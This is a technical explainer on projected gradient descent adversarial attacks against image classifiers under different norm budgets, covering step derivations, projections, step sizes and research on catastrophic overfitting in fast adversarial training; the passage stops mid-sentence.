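# Projected gradient descent attacks under ℓp norm limits: how the choice of p changes them in high dimensions

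## What a projected gradient descent attack is

A projected gradient descent (PGD) attack is a method for finding a small change to a machine-learning model's input that makes the model give a wrong answer. The usual target is an image classifier. The attacker changes a picture's pixel values over a series of steps, and after each step brings the total change back within a fixed limit if it has gone over. The resulting inputs are called adversarial examples, and they often look identical to the originals to a person. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) changed the label that GoogLeNet, a large classifier of the time, gave to a photograph by moving each input value by about the smallest amount that an 8-bit image file can record. Researchers now also use PGD to test how robust models are. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes PGD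 and its adaptive variant, Auto-PGD, as a nearly universal benchmark for model robustness.

The perturbation must be small, and its size is usually measured with a norm, a single number computed from all the changes to the input. The common norms form a family with one parameter, p. The choice of p affects which perturbations the attacker may use and how the attack should search among them. When inputs have thousands of values, it also affects how much damage a given limit permits.

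### The attack as a maximisation problem

The input x is a list of d numbers, where d is the input dimension. A 32×32 colour image from CIFAR-10, a standard ten-class dataset, has d = 3,072. A 224×224 colour image, the usual size for the much larger ImageNet dataset, has d = 150,528. Each number in x lies between 0 and 1, a restriction known as the pixel box. The attacker adds a perturbation δ, also a list of d numbers, to make the model misclassify x + δ.

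Misclassification is a yes-or-no outcome, which gives an algorithm nothing to climb. So the attacker works with the loss L(x + δ, y), a smooth measure of how badly the model's output fits the correct label y. The attack then becomes

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y),$$

where the budget ε is the largest norm that δ may have. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this formulation standard for p = ∞, and Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, wrote it out for general p. It is model training turned around. Training holds the data fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss, whereas the attack holds the weights fixed and adjusts the data to raise it. Both need gradients, so the attacker must have full access to the model. This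 is the white-box setting, which Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) also assume in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust models.

The loss is only a stand-in for error, so a model can classify an image with a higher loss correctly and still misclassify one with a lower loss. Liu and colleagues give an example with two perturbed versions of the same image, both within the same budget. The first had a loss of 1.196, but the model still ranked the correct label first, at 30% probability, because the rest of the probability was spread over nine wrong labels. The second had a lower loss, 1.057, but fooled the model because a single wrong label had 57%. The usual loss, cross-entropy, depends only on the probability of the correct label, not on how the rest is divided among the wrong ones.

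Solving the maximisation exactly is infeasible for networks of any substantial size, and Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. A successful attack shows that the model is vulnerable at that input, but if an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. Robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly after an attack, is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and a weak attack makes a model look safer than it is.

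Attack success rates can be hard to compare because papers calculate them differently. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues, 2023) includes inputs that the model misclassified before the attack, while *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) includes only those it had classified correctly. For a model with 87% accuracy on unperturbed inputs, the success rate at a budget of zero is 13% under the first convention and 0% under the second.

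### Three norms and their balls

For finite p, the $\ell_p$ norm of a perturbation is

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{d} |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

At p = 1, the ℓp norm is the sum of the absolute changes to the input values. At p = 2, it is the Euclidean length of the change. As p grows, the largest change dominates the norm, and in the limit p = ∞, the norm is the largest absolute change to any one value.

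The perturbations with $\ell_p$ norm at most ε form the $\ell_p$ ball, whose shape depends heavily on p. In three dimensions, the $\ell_1$ ball is an octahedron with its corners on the axes, the $\ell_2$ ball is round, and the $\ell_\infty$ ball is a cube. In d dimensions, the $\ell_1$ ball has 2d corners, where a single input value changes by ε and the rest stay the same. The $\ell_\infty$ ball has $2^d$ corners, where every input value changes by ε, either up or down. The $\ell_2$ ball has no corners and extends equally far in every direction.

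An $\ell_\infty$ budget caps the change to each pixel value separately, so the attacker can change all of them at once. An $\ell_1$ budget caps the total change but, as Shirian and colleagues stress, not how the attacker distributes it. A few large changes and many tiny changes across the whole image can use the same amount of the budget.

These shapes are similar in size in two or three dimensions but differ a lot in thousands. With the same ε, the $\ell_1$ ball sits inside the $\ell_2$ ball, which sits inside the cube. A corner of the cube is $\sqrt{d}$ times as far from the centre as the surface of the $\ell_2$ ball, a factor of about 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for a 224×224 image.

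### The usual budgets

On CIFAR-10 the customary budgets are 8/255 for $\ell_\infty$, 0.5 for $\ell_2$ and 12 for $\ell_1$, the three values that Croce and Hein (2021) give in *Mind the Box*, a study of $\ell_1$ attacks. Read as plain numbers, they suggest that the $\ell_1$ attacker has nearly 400 times the freedom of the $\ell_\infty$ attacker. But the numbers measure different things. A little arithmetic with d = 3,072 puts them on common scales:

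| Budget | Largest change to one value | Change per value if all change equally | Largest total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$: 8/255 | 8/255 | 8/255 | 96.4 |
| $\ell_2$: 0.5 | 127.5/255 | 2.3/255 | 27.7 |
| $\ell_1$: 12 | 255/255, where the pixel box stops it | 1.0/255 | 12 |

The $\ell_1$ budget allows the least total change of the three but the largest change to any single value. It lets the attacker turn a dozen values from fully off to fully on.

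If each value changes by roughly the same amount, the $\ell_p$ norm of the perturbation grows like $d^{1/p}$, so Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, convert between norms by setting $\varepsilon_p = \varepsilon_\infty d^{1/p}$. Starting from 8/255, this rule gives 1.74 for $\ell_2$ and 96.4 for $\ell_1$, about three and a half times and eight times the customary budgets, which are evidently not conversions of one another. Croce and colleagues, whose leaderboards cover $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$, take their budgets from earlier literature, which chose them so that an image's true label should stay the same everywhere inside the ball. Budgets also vary with the dataset and the study. Croce and colleagues lower the $\ell_\infty$ budget to 4/255 for ImageNet, and Shirian and colleagues use an $\ell_1$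 budget of 4 on CIFAR-10. Saying that one norm's attacks are "stronger" than another's therefore means little unless the budgets are stated.

### The loop

With the problem and the ball fixed, PGD itself takes four lines:

1. Start from δ = 0, or from a random point in the ball.
2. Compute the gradient g of L(x + δ, y) with respect to δ, and take a step of size α in a direction derived from g.
3. If δ has left the ball, replace it with the nearest point of the ball, by Euclidean distance.
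4. Repeat lines 2 and 3 T times, then return x + δ.

Line 3 is the projection. The word "descent" comes from optimisation, where the standard task is to minimise. The attack uses gradient ascent on the loss, which is the same as gradient descent on its negative.

In line 2, p determines how the attacker turns the gradient into a step, because the most effective direction depends on the shape of the ball. In line 3, it determines the set onto which the attacker projects. Both operations are simple for p = ∞. The step moves each entry of δ by α in the direction of its gradient's sign, and the projection clips each entry to the interval from −ε to ε. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 model using T = 7 steps of α = 2/255 with ε = 8/255. With these settings, an entry that starts at zero and whose gradient keeps the same sign reaches the limit after four steps and stays there.

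This climb may not end at the highest point of the loss, because a neural network's loss has many separate peaks. The best reason to trust it is an experiment by Mądry and colleagues, who ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of five images from CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The runs ended at different perturbations, typically at angles near 90° to one another, but at very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. If all the peaks that a gradient method can reach are about equally high, it hardly matters which one the attack finds. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that higher isolated peaks could still exist. They also tested only $\ell_\infty$ balls, so the result may not hold for p = 1.

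More steps and restarts still make the attack slightly stronger. The same group's robust MNIST model had 93.2% accuracy against 40 steps from one starting point, and 89.3% against 100 steps with 20 restarts.

### From one step to many

PGD grew out of a one-step attack. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks behave almost linearly around an input, and drew from this the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which sets

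$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g).$$

The fast gradient sign method is $\ell_\infty$ PGD with a single step of size α = ε, starting from zero perturbation. It needs only one gradient computation. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, it raised the error rate of a simple softmax classifier to 99.9% and that of a deeper network to 89.4%.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, replaced FGSM's single step with many small sign steps of 1/255, clipping after each one. They called this the basic iterative method. On ImageNet it produced better adversarial images than FGSM for budgets below 48/255. Mądry and colleagues added the random starting point, identified the procedure as projected gradient descent, and argued that it was about the strongest attack possible using only gradients. More steps lowered the accuracy of their robust CIFAR-10 model,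 which classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, 56.1% after FGSM, 50.0% after seven PGD steps and 45.8% after twenty.

That model came from adversarial training, in which the developer trains a model on perturbed inputs that an attack generates anew as training goes on. Training then minimises the loss at the worst perturbation the attack can find, instead of the loss on clean data.

How well adversarial training protects a model depends on the attack's norm. A CIFAR-10 model that Maini and colleagues trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks kept 50.7% accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attacks with a budget of 0.03, but only 16.0% under $\ell_1$ attacks with a budget of 12. This is roughly what we would expect from the shapes, because the $\ell_1$ ball extends far beyond the $\ell_\infty$ cube along each axis.

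Training against an attack with T steps is roughly T times slower, so developers are tempted to use a single step. This can cause a failure that Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, named catastrophic overfitting, in which the model resists the attack used in training but not a stronger one. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) describe in *SORA*, a recent attempt at a remedy, how accuracy against PGD can fall to nearly zero within a few epochs (passes through the training data) while accuracy against FGSM rises sharply, sometimes past the accuracy on clean images. When Wong and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model with full-size FGSM steps from a zero start, it had 85.18% clean accuracy and 0.00% accuracy against PGD. Starting each step from a random point instead raised accuracy against PGD to 44.01%.

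### Treating the model as linear near x

Everything above the level of the bare algorithm, including any prediction of how an attack should scale with d, rests on one approximation. Close to x, replace the loss with its first-order Taylor expansion:

$$L(x+\delta,\, y) \approx L(x, y) + g^{\top}\delta,$$

where g is now the gradient at x itself. The hard maximisation turns into an easy one, which is to find the δ in the ball that lines up best with a fixed vector. It has an exact solution for every p, and the resulting rise in loss is ε times a suitable measure of the gradient's size (its dual norm).

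Evidence on the accuracy of the first-order approximation is mixed. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that first-order predictions closely matched their experiments, and Mądry and colleagues report that for small ε the loss is often linear enough for FGSM to land near the examples that PGD finds. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined piecewise linear networks, which divide the input space into regions and are exactly linear within each, and found that an image and its FGSM counterpart lay in different regions. The networks were also less linear along the path between the two than along a path in a random direction.

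That finding refutes the strict claim that one linear piece covers both points. It is weaker evidence against the linear approximation, since many short segments joined together can still stay close to a straight line. The gap between 56.1% and 45.8% on the robust CIFAR-10 model is a more practical measure of the approximation's error, because the later steps would not improve the attack if the loss were exactly linear. PGD also relies less on the approximation than FGSM does. It recomputes the gradient after every step, so the loss has to be close to linear only over a distance of α at a time (2/255 in that experiment), not across the whole ball.

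## The gradient step under each norm

Under the linear approximation, the best perturbation is the δ in the $\ell_p$ ball that maximizes $g^\top\delta$. This δ is the steepest-ascent step, and the predicted rise in loss, $g^\top\delta$, is the first-order gain. PGD uses the same formula at every iteration, with the step size α in place of ε.

### Deriving the step

For p strictly between 1 and ∞, let q be the number with 1/p + 1/q = 1, known as the dual exponent. It equals 2 when p = 2, falls towards 1 as p grows, and grows without limit as p approaches 1. The derivation is a chain of three inequalities:

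$$g^\top\delta \;\le\; \sum_i |g_i|\,|\delta_i| \;\le\; \|g\|_q\,\|\delta\|_p \;\le\; \varepsilon\,\|g\|_q .$$

The first becomes an equality when each $\delta_i$ has the same sign as $g_i$, and the last when the attacker spends the whole budget. The middle one is Hölder's inequality. It rests on a fact about any two non-negative numbers a and b:

$$ab \le \frac{a^p}{p} + \frac{b^q}{q},$$

with equality only when $a^p = b^q$. To see why this holds for positive a and b, write $a = e^{s/p}$ and $b = e^{t/q}$. The product ab is then the exponential of a weighted average of s and t, and because the exponential curve bends upwards, that is at most the weighted average of $e^s$ and $e^t$, which is the right-hand side.

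We set $a = |\delta_i|/\|\delta\|_p$ and $b = |g_i|/\|g\|_q$ and sum the inequality over all coordinates. The terms $a^p$ and $b^q$ each sum to 1, so the right-hand side is $1/p + 1/q = 1$. Multiplying both sides by $\|\delta\|_p \|g\|_q$ gives Hölder's inequality.

The condition for equality also gives the step itself. It requires $|\delta_i|/\varepsilon = (|g_i|/\|g\|_q)^{q/p}$ in every coordinate, and q/p is the same as q − 1. Hence

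$$\delta_i = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\left(\frac{|g_i|}{\|g\|_q}\right)^{q-1}.$$

This perturbation has $\ell_p$ norm ε and gains $\varepsilon\|g\|_q$. Unless the gradient is zero, no other point in the ball gains as much. The factor $\|g\|_q$ is the dual norm of the gradient, and its growth with input dimension determines how attack strength scales.

When p = ∞, no coordinate can move by more than ε, so the gain is at most $\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i| = \varepsilon\|g\|_1$. When p = 1, the absolute changes across all coordinates sum to at most ε, and each unit of change adds at most $\max_i|g_i|$, so the gain is at most $\varepsilon\|g\|_\infty$.

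The general formula comes from Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), who derived it with Lagrange multipliers in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*. They wrote the exponent as 1/(p − 1), which equals q − 1. They wanted to train better models. Training on the worst perturbation of the linearised loss is equivalent to ordinary training plus a penalty of $\varepsilon\|g\|_q$ on the size of the gradient. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015) gave the steps for p = 1, 2 and ∞ in *Understanding Adversarial Training*.

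### How p divides up the budget

The formula is easiest to read by comparing two coordinates:

$$\frac{|\delta_i|}{|\delta_j|} = \left(\frac{|g_i|}{|g_j|}\right)^{1/(p-1)}.$$

Suppose the gradient in one coordinate is a tenth of the gradient in another. At p = 2, the first coordinate moves a tenth as far as the second. At p = 4 it moves 46% as far, and at p = 32 it moves 93% as far. At p = 1.5 it moves a hundredth as far, and at p = 1.1 it moves one ten-billionth as far.

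As p goes to infinity, the exponent goes to zero and every coordinate with a non-zero gradient moves by the same amount. This gives the sign step, $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$, which FGSM uses. At p = 2, the exponent is 1 and the step is the normalised gradient, $\varepsilon g/\|g\|_2$. As p falls to 1, the exponent grows without limit and the whole budget goes to the coordinate j with the largest $|g_j|$, so $\delta_j = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_j)$.

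Lyu and colleagues thought this last result intuitive, because when the total change is limited, it makes sense to put all of it where it has the most effect. (The p = 1 formula they printed omits the absolute value and the sign, so it picks the wrong coordinate if the entry of g with the largest absolute value is negative.) They were less keen on p = 1 for training, because the penalty $\|g\|_\infty$ acts on only one coordinate at a time. They also thought the p = ∞ penalty unnatural, because it treats some directions differently from others, so they recommended p = 2. Their evidence for p = 2 is thin. On unperturbed MNIST digits, their convolutional network had an error rate of 0.39% with the p = 2 penalty and 0.41% with p = ∞, a difference of two images in 10,000, compared with 0.45% with neither penalty.

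### A four-coordinate example

For a model with four inputs and gradient g = (3, −2, 1, 0), p = 1.5 gives a dual exponent of 3, so $\|g\|_3 = (27 + 8 + 1)^{1/3} \approx 3.30$. Each entry of the step is then ε times the square of $|g_i|/3.30$, with the sign of $g_i$. The same calculation gives the other rows.

| p | q | Steepest-ascent step δ | First-order gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 1 | ε (1, −1, 1, 0) | 6ε |
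| 2 | 2 | ε (0.80, −0.53, 0.27, 0) | 3.74ε |
| 1.5 | 3 | ε (0.83, −0.37, 0.09, 0) | 3.30ε |
| 1 | ∞ | ε (1, 0, 0, 0) | 3ε |

The third coordinate moves by the full ε at p = ∞ and not at all at p = 1. The fourth has zero gradient, so moving it gains nothing. For finite p, moving it would use up some of the norm limit, but at p = ∞ it doesn't restrict how far the other coordinates can move, so any value between −ε and ε works equally well.

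At the same ε, the gain falls as p decreases because each ball in the table lies inside the one above it. Per unit of Euclidean length, however, the four steps gain 3.46 ($\ell_\infty$), 3.74 ($\ell_2$), 3.64 and 3.00, in table order. The $\ell_2$ step gains the most by this measure because it follows the gradient, which is the direction of steepest increase for a given Euclidean length.

Some published $\ell_1$ attacks do not use the step in the last row. That step solves the linear problem exactly, but Croce and Hein point out that it works badly when the attack has few iterations. Godfrey and colleagues divide the gradient by its $\ell_1$ norm instead. In the example, this gives ε(0.50, −0.33, 0.17, 0), which also uses the whole $\ell_1$ budget but gains only 2.33ε. Two attacks called $\ell_1$ PGD can therefore take quite different steps.

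### Where the step jumps

At p = 1, a tiny change in the gradient can move the entire perturbation to a different coordinate. If g = (2.01, −2.00), the step is ε(1, 0), but if g = (2.00, −2.01), it is ε(0, −1). The gain is 2.01ε in both cases. At p = 1.5, the same change in the gradient moves the step only from ε(0.633, −0.627) to ε(0.627, −0.633).

The sign step does not depend on how the gradient's entries rank by size, but it jumps when an entry crosses zero. If an entry goes from 0.001 to −0.001, the corresponding change to the input goes from +ε to −ε. For every p strictly between 1 and ∞, the step varies continuously with the gradient wherever the gradient is nonzero.

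Although the step is continuous, it changes very steeply near zero when p is above 2, because the exponent is then below 1. At p = 32, a coordinate with a thousandth of another's gradient still moves 80% as far. A little noise in the smallest gradient entries can therefore alter a large part of the perturbation.

### How evenly the gradient is spread

How much the steps for different p disagree depends on whether a few coordinates hold most of the gradient or many share it. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, measure this with the participation ratio, a quantity from quantum mechanics that counts roughly how many components of a vector matter. The original version is $(\|g\|_2/\|g\|_4)^4$. They add a variant that suits attacks better:

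$$\mathrm{PR}_1 = \left(\frac{\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2}\right)^2 .$$

Both measures equal 1 when only one entry is non-zero and d when all entries have the same magnitude. For g = (3, −2, 1, 0), the original is 2 and the variant is 2.57.

The variant has two direct readings. Its square root is the ratio of the $\ell_\infty$ gain to the $\ell_2$ gain at equal ε, here 6/3.74 ≈ 1.60. It also fixes the angle θ between the sign step and the gradient. If no entry of the gradient is zero,

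$$\cos\theta = \sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_1/d}\,.$$

In the example, the sign step is zero where the gradient is zero, so 3 replaces d and the angle is 22°. When all entries have the same magnitude, the angle is zero, and the sign step and the normalised gradient differ only in length. When one entry dominates and the rest are tiny but not zero, the angle can reach 89° with 3,072 inputs. If the entries resembled independent draws from a normal distribution, the angle would be about 37°.

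The p = 1 step behaves the opposite way. The cosine of its angle with the gradient is $\|g\|_\infty/\|g\|_2$, so the step points close to the gradient's direction when one coordinate dominates and far from it when the gradient is spread over many coordinates. For a gradient with 3,072 normally distributed entries, the angle is around 86°. Mehouachi and Jabari prove that for p of 2 and above, the angle between the step and the gradient never decreases as p increases.

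If the loss were exactly linear, the sign step would be the best $\ell_\infty$ perturbation, even when the gradient is concentrated in a few coordinates and the angle between the two is wide. Curvature can make the sign step a worse choice because it moves every coordinate by the full ε, including those whose gradient is so close to zero that its sign may reverse before the step is complete.

### The step as a fixed point

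Curvature also means that the gradient at the end of a step differs from the one at its start. Mehouachi and Jabari build this into the formula by evaluating the gradient at the perturbed input. Writing g(δ) for the gradient at x + δ, they look for a perturbation that satisfies

$$\delta_i = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(g_i(\delta)\big)\left(\frac{|g_i(\delta)|}{\|g(\delta)\|_q}\right)^{q-1}.$$

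δ must be the steepest-ascent step for the gradient at the point δ leads to. Applying the right-hand side once, starting from δ = 0, gives the ordinary one-step attack. Applying it repeatedly gives an attack that needs no step size or projection, because each new δ already has norm ε.

The argument assumes that the loss curves upwards throughout the ball, which puts its maximum on the boundary. Mehouachi and Jabari support this with plots of the loss around training images, where upward curvature appears within about ten epochs. For p = 2 they also prove that the repetition converges to a single answer if $2\varepsilon\|H\|/\|g\|_2$ is below 1, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. This means the gradient must be large compared with how much it can change across the ball. For p above 2 they prove a weaker result, which requires every entry of the gradient to stay away from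 zero.

Havens, Keivan and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting PGD Attacks for Stability Analysis of Large-Scale Nonlinear Systems*, had already used a repeated boundary step outside image classification, to find starting states from which a controlled system, such as an inverted pendulum, fails to settle. Standard PGD with raw gradients needed many more iterations as the simulation got longer, because the gradient shrank and the steps shrank with it. The repeated boundary step converged at roughly the same rate for every simulation length because it discards the gradient's size. This advantage comes from normalisation, and image attacks that use sign steps or normalised gradients share it.

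### Concentrated gradients and catastrophic overfitting

Mehouachi and Jabari developed these measures to explain catastrophic overfitting in one-step training. They began by training WideResNet-28-10, a large image classifier, twice on CIFAR-10. In the run with one-step $\ell_\infty$ attacks at ε = 8/255, robustness to 50-step PGD eventually collapsed. The other run used one-step $\ell_2$ attacks at ε = 32/255, and robustness to $\ell_2$ attacks of the same size remained stable.

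This comparison changes the size of the perturbation as well as the norm. A sign step of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 has a Euclidean length of about 1.74, roughly fourteen times the $\ell_2$ budget of 0.125 used to train the stable model.

They then tried values of p in between, keeping ε at 8/255 and training for 30 epochs. With p = 2 or 4, training was stable, but accuracy against 50-step $\ell_\infty$ PGD reached only 20–40%. With p of 32 or more, the models did better at first and then collapsed. The threshold was about 16 to 32 on CIFAR-10, higher on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and 16 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

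Lowering p at fixed ε also shortens the step. Its length is at most $\varepsilon d^{1/2-1/p}$, which for CIFAR-10 is 13% of the sign step's length at p = 4 and 78% at p = 32. A shorter step can prevent the collapse without any change of norm. In the same paper, plain FGSM training had 61.58% accuracy at ε = 4/255 and 0.00% at 8/255, measured with AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks. It is therefore unclear from the runs with fixed p whether a lower p helps by changing the step's direction or by shortening it.

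More specific evidence comes from tracking the gradient during training. Both participation ratios dropped sharply as the collapse began, and the angle between the gradient and its sign vector widened. Mehouachi and Jabari conclude that the collapse happens when concentrated gradients meet the $\ell_\infty$ constraint. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but also with concentration being a symptom of the collapse. In their supplementary material, they call the pattern preliminary and say that the relationship needs deeper study.

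They turned the idea into a training method that picks p separately for each image. It uses a second measure, the entropy gap. With $\rho_i = |g_i|/\|g\|_1$, the share of the gradient in coordinate i, the gap is

$$\Delta H = -\frac{1}{d}\sum_i \log\rho_i + \sum_i \rho_i\log\rho_i .$$

$\Delta H$ is zero when all shares are equal. Very small entries can make it large, whereas the participation ratio depends mainly on the large entries, so both can fall together, as they did at the onset of the collapse. For q close to 1, the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the $\ell_p$ step is approximately $\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_1/d}\,(1 + (q-1)\Delta H)$. The developer chooses how much smaller this angle should be than the sign step's, usually 1–10%, and solves for q. For the three non-zero entries of the earlier example, a 10% reduction gives q ≈ 1.08, or p ≈ 13.

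The method, called $\ell_p$-FGSM, avoided the collapse on CIFAR-10 at every budget tested. The figures below are accuracies under AutoAttack, averaged over three runs. N-FGSM is a one-step method that adds stronger random noise before the step than random-start FGSM does.

| ε | FGSM | Random-start FGSM | N-FGSM | $\ell_p$-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 61.58% | 54.85% | 59.81% | 62.12% |
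| 8/255 | 0.00% | 35.77% | 41.65% | 42.43% |
| 16/255 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 22.50% | 25.89% |

On ImageNet with a budget of 6/255, FGSM training gave 0.08% accuracy against 50-step PGD, compared with 17.12% for N-FGSM and 19.79% for the adaptive method. The adaptive method therefore does more than weaken the training attack enough to keep training from failing, since that alone would have reduced robustness at the full budget.

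A smaller experiment isolates the effect of the step better. Mehouachi and Jabari took one training recipe, with a noisy start and a term that keeps the model's outputs consistent, and ran it with each kind of step on three random seeds. One sign-step run collapsed at epoch 37, its accuracy against ten-step PGD falling from 47% to 16%, while no adaptive-step run collapsed. AutoAttack accuracy was 49.34% in the other two sign-step runs and 49.62% with the adaptive step, so the choice of p affected stability far more than final robustness. However, one collapse in three runs is weak evidence. The adaptive method without the noisy start and consistency term also overfitted catastrophically on CIFAR-100, late in training, at the setting chosen for CIFAR-10.

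The same theory may explain why random noise helps one-step training. Mehouachi and Jabari prove that adding noise directly to a gradient very probably raises $\mathrm{PR}_1$ in high dimensions, provided enough of the gradient's entries are small compared with the noise. Noise weaker than every entry lowers $\mathrm{PR}_1$ slightly on average. But random-start methods add noise to the image, and Mehouachi and Jabari acknowledge that this might not affect the gradient in the same way.

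Other researchers explain the collapse differently. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) attributes it to the narrow range of directions that a single step can produce. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) links it to the loss of features that several classes share.

Pan (2026) gives the most detailed alternative explanation in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*. Pan retrained a smaller CIFAR-10 network with FGSM and saved its weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. A running average of the weights kept 44–46% accuracy against PGD throughout. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones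 changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69–77% of the robustness. Pan's explanation is that the weights drift in a direction that barely changes the training loss, so training does not bring them back.

Pan also found that the cosine between the one-step attack and a ten-step PGD attack fell from 0.82 to 0.00 during the collapse, so the sign step no longer gave a useful attack direction. This is compatible with Mehouachi and Jabari's account, because the drift in the weights could cause the gradient to concentrate. To prevent the collapse, Pan resets the weights to their running average whenever robustness drops. This worked in a training method designed for it, but failed in plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts too.

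## Projection, step size and values of p between 1 and 2

When a step carries the perturbation out of the ball, PGD projects it back to the nearest allowed point. PGD uses Euclidean distance to find this point for every p, so each ball needs its own projection.

### The three projections

Let u be a perturbation that has just left the ball. For p = ∞, the projection clips each entry to between −ε and ε, as described earlier. The $\ell_2$ ball is round, so the nearest point lies on the line from u to the centre, and the projection multiplies every entry by $\varepsilon/\|u\|_2$.

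The $\ell_1$ ball takes more work. The attacker has to cut the total change from $\|u\|_1$ to ε while moving u as little as possible. Cutting one entry by t adds t² to the squared distance, so the last part of a large cut costs more than the first part of a small one. The cheapest solution is to cut every entry by the same amount τ, except that entries smaller than τ stop at zero:

$$\delta_i = \mathrm{sign}(u_i)\,\max(|u_i| - \tau,\ 0).$$

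The threshold τ has to bring the total to exactly ε. Duchi, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues (2008), in *Efficient Projections onto the ℓ1-Ball for Learning in High Dimensions*, find it by sorting:

1. Sort the magnitudes of u from largest to smallest, $v_1 \ge v_2 \ge \dots \ge v_d$.
2. For each j, compute $\tau_j = (v_1 + \dots + v_j - \varepsilon)/j$, the threshold that would be right if exactly j entries stayed non-zero.
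3. Find the largest j for which $v_j > \tau_j$, and use that $\tau_j$ as τ.

For example, take u = (6, −3, 1) and ε = 5, both in units of 1/255. The candidate thresholds are 1, 2 and 1.67. The second magnitude, 3, exceeds its candidate, but the third, 1, does not, so τ = 2 and the projection is (4, −1, 0).

Clipping u at 2 gives (2, −2, 1), which is what the $\ell_1$ projection subtracted from u. The same relation holds for any u and is a case of Moreau's decomposition. *PDPGD* (Matyasko and Chau, 2021) uses this identity in an attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation instead of working within a fixed norm limit. Its $\ell_1$ step doesn't need sorting because a penalty weight sets the threshold.

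Sorting takes O(d log d) time and the other steps take O(d). Duchi and colleagues also give a randomised version that avoids a full sort and takes O(d) time on average. Perez, Ament and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Projection Algorithms onto the Weighted ℓ1 Ball*, give a method that takes O(d) time even in the worst case, and report projecting a vector of ten million entries in 8 milliseconds. A 224×224 image has far fewer entries, so projection should take little time compared with computing a gradient through a large network. Croce and Hein project exactly onto the part of the $\ell_1$ ball inside the pixel box in O(d log d) time, the same order as the sorting method without the box.

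### Rescaling instead of projecting

A simpler way to return to the ball is to multiply the perturbation $u$ by $\varepsilon/\|u\|_p$. This always gives a point with norm ε, but in general it gives the nearest point only when p = 2. The table compares the two operations for the same u and ε.

| Ball | Projection | Distance moved | Rescaling | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | (5, −3, 1) | 1.00 | (5, −2.5, 0.83) | 1.13 |
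| $\ell_2$ | (4.42, −2.21, 0.74) | 1.78 | (4.42, −2.21, 0.74) | 1.78 |
| $\ell_1$ | (4, −1, 0) | 3.00 | (3, −1.5, 0.5) | 3.39 |

Godfrey and colleagues rescale the perturbation for all three norms. At p = ∞, this mainly slows the attack compared with clipping. Suppose two coordinates of the perturbation are at ε and ε/2, and the next sign step adds ε/4 to both. Clipping returns the first to ε and leaves the second at 0.75ε. Rescaling multiplies both by 0.8, which also returns the first to ε but reduces the second to 0.6ε.

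The difference is more serious at p = 1, because rescaling never sets an entry to zero. Combining rescaling with Godfrey and colleagues' steps along the gradient gives an attack quite unlike the usual $\ell_1$ one. Suppose the loss is exactly linear with g = (3, −2, 1, 0), as in the earlier example, and the attack starts from zero. Each step follows g and rescaling preserves direction, so the attack never improves on the 2.33ε gain of ε(0.50, −0.33, 0.17, 0), however many steps it takes.

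With the threshold projection, the same steps lead to the best point in the ball. If α = ε/10, the perturbation reaches the surface after ten steps, at the same point where the rescaled attack stays. From there, each step adds most to the first entry and each projection shrinks all non-zero entries by the same amount, so the budget gradually moves to the first entry. The third entry reaches zero after 20 steps and the second after 60, which leaves ε(1, 0, 0, 0), with a gain of 3ε.

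### How long a step should be

The step size has the same units as the budget, so a value that suits one norm can be useless for another. An attacker taking the 2/255 steps that Mądry and colleagues used for $\ell_\infty$ would need at least 64 steps to use up the usual $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, and 1,530 steps to use up the $\ell_1$ budget of 12. Input dimension also matters if the attacker fixes the Euclidean length of the step. A step of length 0.1, spread evenly over all the inputs, has an $\ell_1$ norm of 5.5 on CIFAR-10 and 38.8 on a 224×224 image.

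If the steps are too short, the perturbation never reaches the edge of the ball, and the experiment tests a smaller budget than the one reported. Godfrey and colleagues had this problem with some standard step sizes. They derived new ones by treating the attack as a random walk, with independent steps drawn from the same distribution, and ignoring projection and clipping.

For p = 2, each step has Euclidean length α. The products between different steps average to zero, so after T steps the expected squared length of δ is α²T. For the typical length α√T to reach ε, the attacker needs

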